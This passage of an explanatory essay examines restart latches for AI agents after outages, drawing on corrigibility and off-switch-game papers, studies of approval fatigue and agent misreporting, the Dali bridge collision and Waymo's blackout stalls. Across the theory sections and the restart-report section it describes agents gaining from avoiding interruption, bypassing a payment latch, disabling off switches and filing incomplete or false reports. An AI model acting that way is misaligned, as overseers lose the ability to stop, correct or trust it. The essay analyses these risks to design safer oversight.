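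A no-volt release could strengthen this incentive. An agent loses perhaps two minutes of work if it restarts automatically but three hours if it has to wait for the bookkeeper, so it has more to gain from avoiding the interruption. This is the only way the rule might make an agent less safe. Three theoretical papers from 2015 and 2016 help show how serious the problem is and what reduces it.

#### Corrigibility

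The first is *Corrigibility* (2015) by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, a corrigible agent is one that allows people to switch it off. Soares and his co-authors looked for an addition to an agent's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it, that would make the agent accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could achieve was an indifferent agent, which had no reason to disable its off switch but also no reason to prefer a working switch to switching itself off.

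Making an agent indifferent to a wait is harder than making it indifferent to a single shutdown. Suppose the agent scores one point per invoice and handles six an hour, so it loses 18 points during a three-hour wait. A designer could make the interruption neutral by awarding it 18 points. If the award were 15, the agent would still gain 3 points by avoiding the restart, and if it were 20, the agent would gain 2 points by causing one. A fixed award is almost always wrong because the bookkeeper sometimes takes twenty minutes and sometimes a whole afternoon. The designer would have to base the award on the actual length of each wait.

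An indifferent agent would also have no reason to look after the latch. If the gate began accepting expired leases, the agent would gain nothing by reporting it, so the owner has to find such faults by testing.

#### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) models the off switch as an interruption that forces the agent to change its policy, its rule for choosing actions. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions don't alter what it learns to do. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the main result is that off-policy methods still learn the best policy for the reward they were given, provided the interruptions stay within certain limits on frequency.

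Off-policy methods estimate how well the best policy would do, even from experience in which something else chose the actions. Suppose an agent learns from its own results, and its server restarts every Friday at 15:00. A method that scores each action by what followed will give low scores to work begun on Friday afternoons, because the wait for the bookkeeper counts against it. The agent may then learn to hurry on Fridays, which nobody intended. An off-policy method can estimate what the work would have been worth without the interruption.

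Disarming fits this model well, because it forces the agent to follow a policy of only reading and reporting. The limit on how often interruptions occur could be a problem, since a three-hour wait is a long run of interrupted steps. The result also covers only what an agent learns from reward. A language model can read in the office calendar that re-arming takes three hours and plan accordingly, even if its training never penalised an interruption.

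An agent's score should exclude the time it spends waiting for a person to re-arm it, both during training and afterwards. An owner who keeps whichever agent pays the most invoices per day will tend to select the one that best avoids restarts.

#### The off-switch game

The third paper instead examines whether an agent could have a positive reason to let a person decide. In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

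| Robot's choice | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait as the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

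Here E is the expected value, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the agent believes the thirteenth invoice has a 95% chance of being genuine, in which case paying it on time is worth $100, and a 5% chance of being fraudulent, in which case paying it loses $1,000. Paying at once is worth $95 − $50 = $45 on average. A bookkeeper who always decides correctly would allow a genuine bill and stop a fraudulent one, so waiting is worth $95 on average. The incentive to wait is the difference, $50. The agent would wait because the bookkeeper's answer contains information that the agent lacks.

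The paper separates a person's decision from a random event such as lightning, a distinction that fits a power cut well. Lightning strikes whether or not the invoice is genuine, so if chance alone decided whether the payment went ahead, waiting could never beat the better of paying and switching off. The game therefore gives an agent no reason to welcome a power cut, but it does give the agent a reason to accept the wait afterwards, because the bookkeeper's decision to re-arm depends on what has happened to the invoices.

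A second formula shows when that reason is strongest. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those overrulings were random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, so for a given average value, an agent that is less sure of its facts has more to gain from asking.

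An outage should increase that uncertainty, since people may have paid or cancelled invoices in the meantime. The agent should therefore have a stronger incentive to defer just after a restart than at most other times, but only if it has evidence of the outage. A copy restored from a snapshot is as confident as it was before, so the start-up software should put the length of the outage into the model's context.

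#### Adding the cost of delay

The game assumes that the action is worth the same *U* whether the robot performs it at once or after the person has answered. That assumption fails when a restart is delayed. If each hour of waiting holds up $10 worth of other work, whatever the bookkeeper decides about the thirteenth invoice, the incentive to wait falls by $10 an hour. It lasts longer the better the bookkeeper decides.

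| Bookkeeper | Value of waiting, before delay costs | Gain over paying at once | Longest wait that still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | $95 | $50 | 5 hours |
| Allows all genuine bills and half the fraudulent ones | $70 | $25 | 2.5 hours |
| Allows everything | $45 | $0 | None |
| Stops all fraud but also 60% of genuine bills | $38 | −$7 | None |

If a bookkeeper re-arms the agent without looking, the fraudulent bill therefore goes through, and the agent has no reason of its own to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, saying it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

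The paper shows that an agent made too unsure of its judgements is of little use, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose among. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes the same trade-off. A robot has less incentive to allow a switch-off if it is too certain and knows the person to be irrational, but if it is too uncertain it keeps asking and gets little done.

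The game is also limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A disarmed agent has other sources, because it can read its mail and query the bank while it waits. By 14:30 it may be almost certain that the thirteenth invoice is genuine. Waiting longer then gains almost nothing but still costs $10 an hour. Letting a disarmed agent investigate helps the bookkeeper, but it weakens the agent's own reason to wait.

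Today's language models also don't maximise a person's utility with carefully measured uncertainty, so the game describes an ideal that their developers may or may not approach. An owner shouldn't rely on the incentive alone. The gate has to block payments even when the agent has a strong incentive to make them.

#### What Microsoft's draft code asks of models

Developers can also try to train the right conduct directly. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models. Hennis (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that, under the draft, models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and once it is met, a model may not continue or restart until someone renews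 its authorisation.

The last clause is close to a no-volt release, but it applies at a stopping condition rather than after a power loss. If the bill-paying agent's stopping condition is the thirtieth invoice and the power fails at the twelfth, a literal reading would let the agent resume without asking anyone. Adding "or any unplanned interruption" would cover that case.

Two other provisions would help address the differences between agents and motors. Models must bring "durable operations" to people's attention before running them, which presumably includes rented servers and standing orders that outlast the agent. A model must also fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, and BNN Bloomberg adds that any violation counts as a failure. If a developer scored training runs that way, an agent would get no reward for clearing all thirty invoices by bypassing the latch.

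So far these are only intentions. According to Hennis, Microsoft was not using the draft in training, and planned to revise it towards the end of the year to guide model development from 2027. The code covers MAI models but not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. It is, by its own description, a north star, and doesn't guarantee how current models behave. It also governs the model's conduct, whereas a latch has to work even when the model behaves badly.

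The fourth difference would defeat the rule if the agent could reach the latch, because the agent might then have both a motive and the means to remove it. If the gate and the permission service are out of its reach, the rule needs only some additions. The owner should keep re-arming times short, leave the waits out of any score and give the agent no say over when its server restarts. The owner can also check whether the agent is planning around the wait by comparing its work in the hour before a scheduled restart with its work at the same hour on other days. If it makes payments faster and checks less before a restart, the wait is already affecting its behaviour.

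## What the person who re-arms an agent has to check

A lathe operator who presses start after a power cut is standing next to the lathe and can see whether anyone has a hand near the chuck, but the bookkeeper who re-arms the bill-paying agent may be at home, looking at a phone. Machinery standards specify in detail what the person at the control must be able to see, and most of these requirements can be restated for someone who sees only a report.

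### What an operator must be able to see

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, covers the reset that a person uses after a safeguard such as a light curtain has stopped a machine. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* explains that the reset has to be outside the guarded space, in a safe position with a good view for checking that nobody is inside. Phoenix Contact, which makes industrial controls, adds that the reset must be a separate, hand-operated device and may work only while all the safeguards work. It also must not set anything moving by itself, so the machine moves only after a separate start command.

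The control must also respond to a change in the button's signal, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from the German accident insurers, so taping the button down doesn't count as a reset. A script that approves every restart is the equivalent trick for an agent. The permission service can make this harder by requiring a fresh login for each approval.

Many guarded spaces are too large or cluttered to see fully from one spot. For these, the standard suggests a second reset button inside the space. The operator walks in, looks around, presses the inner button, leaves, and presses the outer one within a limited time. ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery* (2025), which covers people who can remain undetected inside guarded spaces, has a clause on this sequence.

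ISO 14118 (*Safety of machinery*, 2017) requires a warning and a delayed start when the operator can't see every danger zone or can't rule out that someone is in one, much as the European machinery rules do. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 also restricts remote access by default, because a distant operator may not notice someone in a danger zone.

By these standards, re-arming an agent is nearly always a blind restart. The agent's danger zone is the accounts and conversations it can change, and any colleague working on them is inside it. Suppose the office manager began paying urgent invoices by hand during the outage and is halfway through entering the thirteenth. The bank's list of payments doesn't show that payment yet, so the bookkeeper can't know about it.

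As in the two-button reset, the office manager could first confirm that they have finished, and the bookkeeper could then re-arm the agent within, say, ten minutes. If nobody is sure who might be working on the invoices, a warning and a delay can replace the first confirmation. The permission service could post in the finance team's chat that the agent will resume at 15:15, and let anyone there postpone the restart.

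### What the restart report should contain

A person who restarts a nuclear reactor can't look inside it either. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor failed to open on an automatic signal, and the operator shut it down by hand about 30 seconds later. The cause was a sticking undervoltage trip, a device similar to the no-volt release. Three days earlier, the operator had shut down the same reactor by hand at almost the same moment as an automatic signal. The reactor stopped, but nobody could tell from that alone whether the automatic system had worked.

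In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every plant how it made sure it fully understood an unscheduled shutdown before restarting. The review guidelines in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* set four conditions for a restart. The review team must know the root cause and the sequence of events, someone must have dealt with the cause, the main safety systems must have responded within their limits, and the review must not have uncovered a new safety concern. Plants must also preserve the physical evidence in case an independent group has to examine it.

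Few agent crashes justify that much work, but an agent's report needs to give the sequence of events for the same reason. An invoice marked "paid" looks the same whether the agent paid it, the office manager paid it, or both did.

The report below is for the bill-paying agent at 15:05, supposing that the office manager paid the thirteenth invoice during the outage.

| Question | Answer in the example | Where the answer should come from |
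|---|---|---|
| What stopped the agent, and for how long? | Power failed at 14:03 and the software restarted at 14:20 | The server's log and the permission service |
| What was under way? | A $1,800 order to the paper supplier, sent at 14:03:05 | The gate's log |
| Which effects are uncertain? | That order, which the bank lists as "processing" | The bank |
| What changed during the outage? | One supplier withdrew an invoice, and another changed its bank details | The mailbox and the accounting system's change history |
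| Who took over the work by hand? | The office manager, who paid invoice 13 and has finished | The bank's payment list and the office manager |
| What will the agent do first? | Pay invoice 14, for $640, to a named account | The agent's proposal, which the gate then enforces |

Only the last answer has to come from the agent, because no outside record contains its next step. The gate can still enforce that answer by recording the payee and amount the bookkeeper saw and refusing any other first payment.

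The agent's account is a poor source for the rest. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models in 477 test variants, under pressures such as orders from an authority or corrupted files, and compared their reports with records of what they had done. Some reports claimed that work was complete after it had failed, and others left out limitations that the agent knew about. An omission is harder to catch than a false claim. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The summary "eleven invoices paid, eighteen outstanding" would be accurate at 14:20, but a bookkeeper who didn't add up the numbers wouldn't notice that it leaves out the twelfth invoice.

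How the report presents its facts also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the breach is visible only in how the agent made the file.

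Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

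Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fuller screens.

The best screen in the experiment is still a reasonable model for a restart report, although people using it approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. It quoted the user's instructions word for word, named the exact action, summarized the action's combined effect in one statement and linked that statement to the records behind it. Hossain and colleagues also recommend showing where evidence is missing. If the bank's website is down, the report should list the twelfth payment as "unknown" rather than leave it out.

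### Whether people read what they approve

The best figures on approval habits come from software developers using coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them.

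Anthropic tested whether people read approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result while it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs and had little to lose.

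However, reports of real damage support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

Approval also changes with experience. Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic figures showing that new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They have partly moved from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. This suits code, which a developer can usually restore from an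 earlier version, much better than payments, where the money may be gone before the bookkeeper steps in.

Developers report the same drift. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

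Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests that agents encourage it because a person who has delegated a task thinks like a manager and asks whether the work is done rather than whether it is safe. An outage probably strengthens this tendency, since the work is already late when the agent's report arrives.

People will probably read a restart report more carefully than these permission prompts, because it arrives rarely and looks more like a plan than a command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the higher rate shows that they read plans, but not that they would spot a fraudulent invoice in one.

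Rarity alone probably won't be enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those asked to approve all 18 actions individually approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Those who could set standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them. Fewer prompts did not lead to stricter answers, although the comparison is imperfect because the second group saw only the requests that their own rules had left open.

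A better check can justify a longer wait. In the earlier example, the thirteenth invoice had a 5% chance of being fraudulent and each hour of waiting cost $10. A bookkeeper who stopped only 13.6% of frauds, and never a genuine bill, would save an average of $6.80 compared with paying at once, enough to cover a 41-minute wait. With the approval rates from the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the saving is about $24, which covers almost two and a half hours. Those rates come from invented tasks, but the difference suggests that an owner who wants a worthwhile latch should put as much effort into the report as into the latch itself.

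### Why people bypass safeguards

People also remove safeguards that get in their way. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study published by German accident insurers, drew on about 1,000 safety experts and a closer look at some 200 machines. DGUV reported that the experts' answers implied tampering affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines.

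DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, most of whom work in safety, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. Nobody counted the machines, so the apparent fall since 2006 is uncertain.

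People defeat safeguards mostly for practical reasons. Respondents said this happened most often for troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In these tasks, someone needs to watch the machine move, and the manufacturer may not have provided a safe way to do it. *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a study of computer-controlled machine tools, gives poor visibility and unusually shaped workpieces as primary reasons. On some machines, operators also thought the guards were there to protect the manufacturer legally.

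Agent users behave similarly. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands. Almost all of these users had a rule so broad that the agent could run practically anything.

Matt's decision to turn on automatic login after FRED's outage fits this pattern. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 makes this partly the designer's responsibility by requiring designers to minimise any motive to defeat a safety function. A technician should be able to troubleshoot a disarmed agent using dummy accounts, and the bookkeeper should be able to re-arm it from a phone. The permission service can also check for signs of a bypass, such as approvals that always arrive two seconds after the report.

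### What a careless press is still worth

Someone could accept all this evidence and still argue for keeping the button, because even if the bookkeeper presses it without reading, a named person then knows that the agent is running and is responsible for what it does.

A notification could provide most of the benefit of knowing that the agent is running without delaying the restart, as the alarms on a ship's steering gear do. But a notification may go unread until Monday, whereas pressing the button is evidence that somebody is reachable when the agent restarts. That person can order the agent to stop within minutes if it starts paying the wrong people.

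Being accountable for the agent is a weaker reason to read the report. In DGUV's survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in a company where they worked or advised, so responsible people often knew and let it continue. Companies that tolerated the practice had defeated safeguards on 33% of their machines, compared with 22.9% in companies that didn't. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that accountability works better when somebody enforces it. A bookkeeper who has to explain every wrong payment made in the first hour after a restart has much more reason to read the report than one whose name is just recorded in a log that nobody opens.

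The button can also shift blame without improving safety. A bookkeeper given a vague report while a manager waits for the agent to resume may conclude, as those machine operators did, that the safeguard exists to protect somebody else. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could see and had the authority to refuse. The permission service should therefore keep an exact copy of the report shown, with the approver's name and the time of approval.

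Accountability is a good reason to require the name of the person who re-arms an agent, but it hardly justifies keeping the agent waiting for hours. If the staff would approve every restart whatever the report contained, the owner could replace manual re-arming with an alarm and a spending limit and lose little protection.

### Who may press, for how many agents and for how long

The person who re-arms an agent should understand the work it does. A technician can tell that the software is working properly but not that a supplier's new bank details are false. The NRC's guidelines for restarting a reactor after a shutdown call for both operational and technical knowledge. The review team's leader comes from plant management and holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. The second member is a technical adviser or an engineer trained to analyse how the plant behaves in abnormal conditions.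 If either disagrees with restarting, the reactor stays off until a separate committee has reviewed the shutdown.

One person's press is enough to re-arm the bill-paying agent after an ordinary crash. Two people, perhaps the bookkeeper and the technician, should agree before anyone clears a lockout or releases a large payment whose outcome is uncertain.

In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. That is a strong reason to run such a check on the agent's proposed first actions and let it veto a restart. But it shouldn't be able to re-arm the agent by itself, because it has only the records to go on, while the office manager may know from a phone call that a supplier has gone out of business. Automatic re-arming would also leave nobody aware of the restart.

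One press can cover several agents if one person can check them together. Suppose a power cut disarms fifty agents that do similar work, and four have uncertain effects. The bookkeeper could read a combined report on the other 46 and re-arm them with one press, then take the four separately. That makes five decisions instead of fifty. The testers' results suggest that few people would still be reading by the fiftieth. An agent that edits the company's website needs its own press, from someone who can judge its work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who sorts work in a similar way. He runs three or four sessions at once with automatic checks, but reviews by hand when the work touches other teams.

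The report can go out of date while the bookkeeper is reading it. The permission service should accept a press only within a few minutes of producing the report, and only if nothing in it has changed. If the payment's status at the bank changes from "processing" to "paid", the bookkeeper needs a new report. The two-button reset also has a time limit, because somebody could walk back into the guarded space after the first press.

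Without a limit, a re-armed agent's permission lasts until the next interruption, which could be months away on a reliable server. It is better to end the permission with the job, so that an agent re-armed to process thirty invoices stops after the thirtieth and a person has to re-arm it for the next batch. Work with no natural end needs an expiry date instead, perhaps a month away. With a much shorter period, people would have to re-arm the agent more often, which would encourage them to approve without reading.

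The service should not offer an "always re-arm" option, even to someone who has approved many restarts. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. If the bookkeeper has approved forty restarts in a row without opening the report, the owner should find out whether the report is too long or whether this agent needs a latch at all.

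## Where waiting for a person does harm

A latch does harm when a person takes longer to re-arm the agent than its job allows. This rarely happens with the bill-paying agent, because most suppliers tolerate a day's delay. But some jobs allow only minutes, and when many machines stop together, even quick decisions about each one can add up to hours. A ship, a fleet of driverless taxis and an airline's computers show the harm such waits can do.

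### The pump that stayed off

The container ship Dali lost electrical power at 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024 while leaving Baltimore. The crew restored it within a minute, but it failed again, and at about 1:29 the ship hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of events. In November 2025, the NTSB put the cost of a new bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

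The ship's generators fed a high-voltage system, which supplied a low-voltage system through a transformer. The low-voltage system ran the lights, the steering pumps, the main engine's cooling pumps and the pump that supplied fuel to the two generators in use.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | A loose wire opened a breaker at the transformer, and the low-voltage system lost power |
| 1:25:08 | The main engine shut down because its cooling water pressure had fallen |
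| 1:25:58 | An electrician closed the breakers by hand, which brought back the lights and two steering pumps but not the fuel pump |
| About 1:27:02 | Fuel pressure dropped, and the two generators began to slow down |
| Soon afterwards | The power management system disconnected both generators, and the whole ship went dark except for its emergency supply |
| About 1:29 | The ship hit the bridge |

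The fuel pump got its power from the generators it supplied. After the pump stopped, the generators ran normally for about two minutes. The pump had power again for the second of those minutes, but it stayed off, as a motor with a no-volt release would. Its controls were two decks below the control room, and AP's *NTSB finds 2 blackouts struck huge cargo ship* describes the way down as completely dark in a blackout. A spare generator started automatically when the others slowed, but the system disconnected them before the spare was ready to take over.

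The builders had installed the pump to flush fuel out of the pipes for maintenance, so it had no need to restart by itself. But the crew had been using it to feed the generators for at least seven months. They believed that the proper supply pumps and their pipes held fuel that broke local emissions rules, and perhaps bacteria, and cleaning them would have taken several days. The proper pumps restart automatically, and the NTSB found that using them would probably have prevented both the second blackout and a similar one in port the day before. Managers ashore were in touch with the ship at least daily but didn't know about the pump.

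An agent's job can also change after its restart rule is set. Suppose a company sets up an agent to summarise its server logs every morning and gives it a no-volt release, since a late summary does no harm. Months later, someone lets the agent restart the company's web shop whenever the logs show that it has crashed. After an outage, the shop now stays closed until a person re-arms the agent, though nobody decided that it should. An owner should therefore review the restart rule whenever an agent takes on new work.

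### Fifty-eight seconds instead of ten

The first blackout lasted 58 seconds because the crew had left the transformer breakers in manual mode. In automatic mode, breakers for a second transformer would have closed after about ten seconds and restored the lights and steering pumps. Neither regulations nor company guidance specified a mode, so the crew could choose. The crew were in the right room and the NTSB called their response timely, but they took almost six times as long as the automatic system would have.

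However, the NTSB found that automatic mode would not have prevented either blackout. The wire would still have come loose, and the fuel pump would still have needed a manual restart. The main engine would still have shut down, leaving the rudder without the propeller wash it needs to steer a slow ship. But automatic mode would have given the crew 48 more seconds to recover the engine and steering. Because the manual pump caused the second blackout and the manual breakers only prolonged the first, the accident is stronger evidence against the pump than against the breakers.

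The NTSB recommended automatic mode while the ship is operating and manual mode when the crew is controlling the breakers by hand for maintenance. This follows the reasoning behind the no-volt release, and the right setting for a ship can therefore change from day to day.

A button on the bridge could have kept the main engine running, but someone had to press it within six seconds of the shutdown alarm, while every other alarm was sounding and the lights were out. The NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect anyone to manage this. A design can formally give a person the final decision without giving them enough time to make it.

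### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis still had power, but they stopped because they were waiting for a person to confirm that they could go. Although the taxis were not restarting, the case helps show what happens when many machines need a decision at once.

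The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the fire, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

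Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some later accounts reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. It may have done so only after an assistant answered, so this figure doesn't show that the confirmations were unnecessary.

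The stopped cars also delayed people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo was in its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and one held up firefighters at the substation. A city bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many such incidents because staff had more urgent work than recording them.

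Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension stopped new rides but left the stopped cars in the road.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Each car did what its designers intended. Waymo kept a check that suited a small fleet with occasional questions, even as the fleet grew.

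### What changed afterwards

Waymo dealt with the problem mainly by having its cars ask people for help less often. By the end of January it had an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the hearing that it now ranks requests by priority and has given its hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

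State rules have since limited some of these waits. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report cars that become immobilised. Some provisions took effect in April 2026, and others follow in stages.

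Waymo's changes addressed dark traffic lights, but cars can get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, when large crowds came to San Francisco for the fireworks, driverless cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill, according to a letter from the city's mayor (quoted in Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). The mayor also cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported several of the city's biggest events.

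A single stopped car can also endanger the person inside it. Barmann recounts a passenger's story from May 2026, when two vandals attacked an immobilised Waymo late at night. For about ten minutes, while they smashed the windscreen, the passenger couldn't get customer service to move the car.

### How long the last agent waits

Suppose *N* agents lose their permission at the same moment, *k* people are available to re-arm them, and each decision takes *s* minutes. Each person has *N/k* agents to deal with, so the last agent waits

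*Ns/k* minutes.

Ten people who spend three minutes on each decision would need 2,000 × 3 ÷ 10 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to get through 2,000 agents. Half of the agents would wait more than five hours. To finish within an hour, the company would need 100 people ready to start as soon as the power returned.

| Case | Agents or cars | People | Minutes each | Wait for the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
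| One bookkeeper, a small fleet | 50 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 hours |
| The example above | 2,000 | 10 | 3 | 10 hours |
| The same, with more staff | 2,000 | 100 | 3 | 1 hour |
| Waymo's whole fleet, if every car asked once | 3,000 | 70 | 1 | 43 minutes |

The staffing in the last row is real. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The one minute per answer is an assumption. Outsiders can't do much better than assume, because the companies don't publish how often their cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies his staff asked refused to say.

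The formula assumes that no new requests arrive while people work through the old ones. In San Francisco, a car that had crossed one dark junction could soon reach another and ask again. If requests arrive at a rate of *r* a minute, the team reduces the backlog only by the difference between its own speed and *r*, so clearing it takes

*N* ÷ (*k/s* − *r*) minutes.

The ten people in the example can make 3.33 decisions a minute. If the power keeps flickering and two agents a minute need re-arming, the backlog shrinks by 1.33 a minute and takes 25 hours to clear instead of ten. If four agents a minute need re-arming, the backlog never clears. This would explain how Waymo's assistants could cope for several hours and then fall behind quickly, since waits stay short while requests are well below the team's capacity but keep growing once requests exceed it.

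Handling the queue badly can make the delay longer than the staff shortage alone would. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first. A human assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while other cars still block it.

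#### Nights and busy staff

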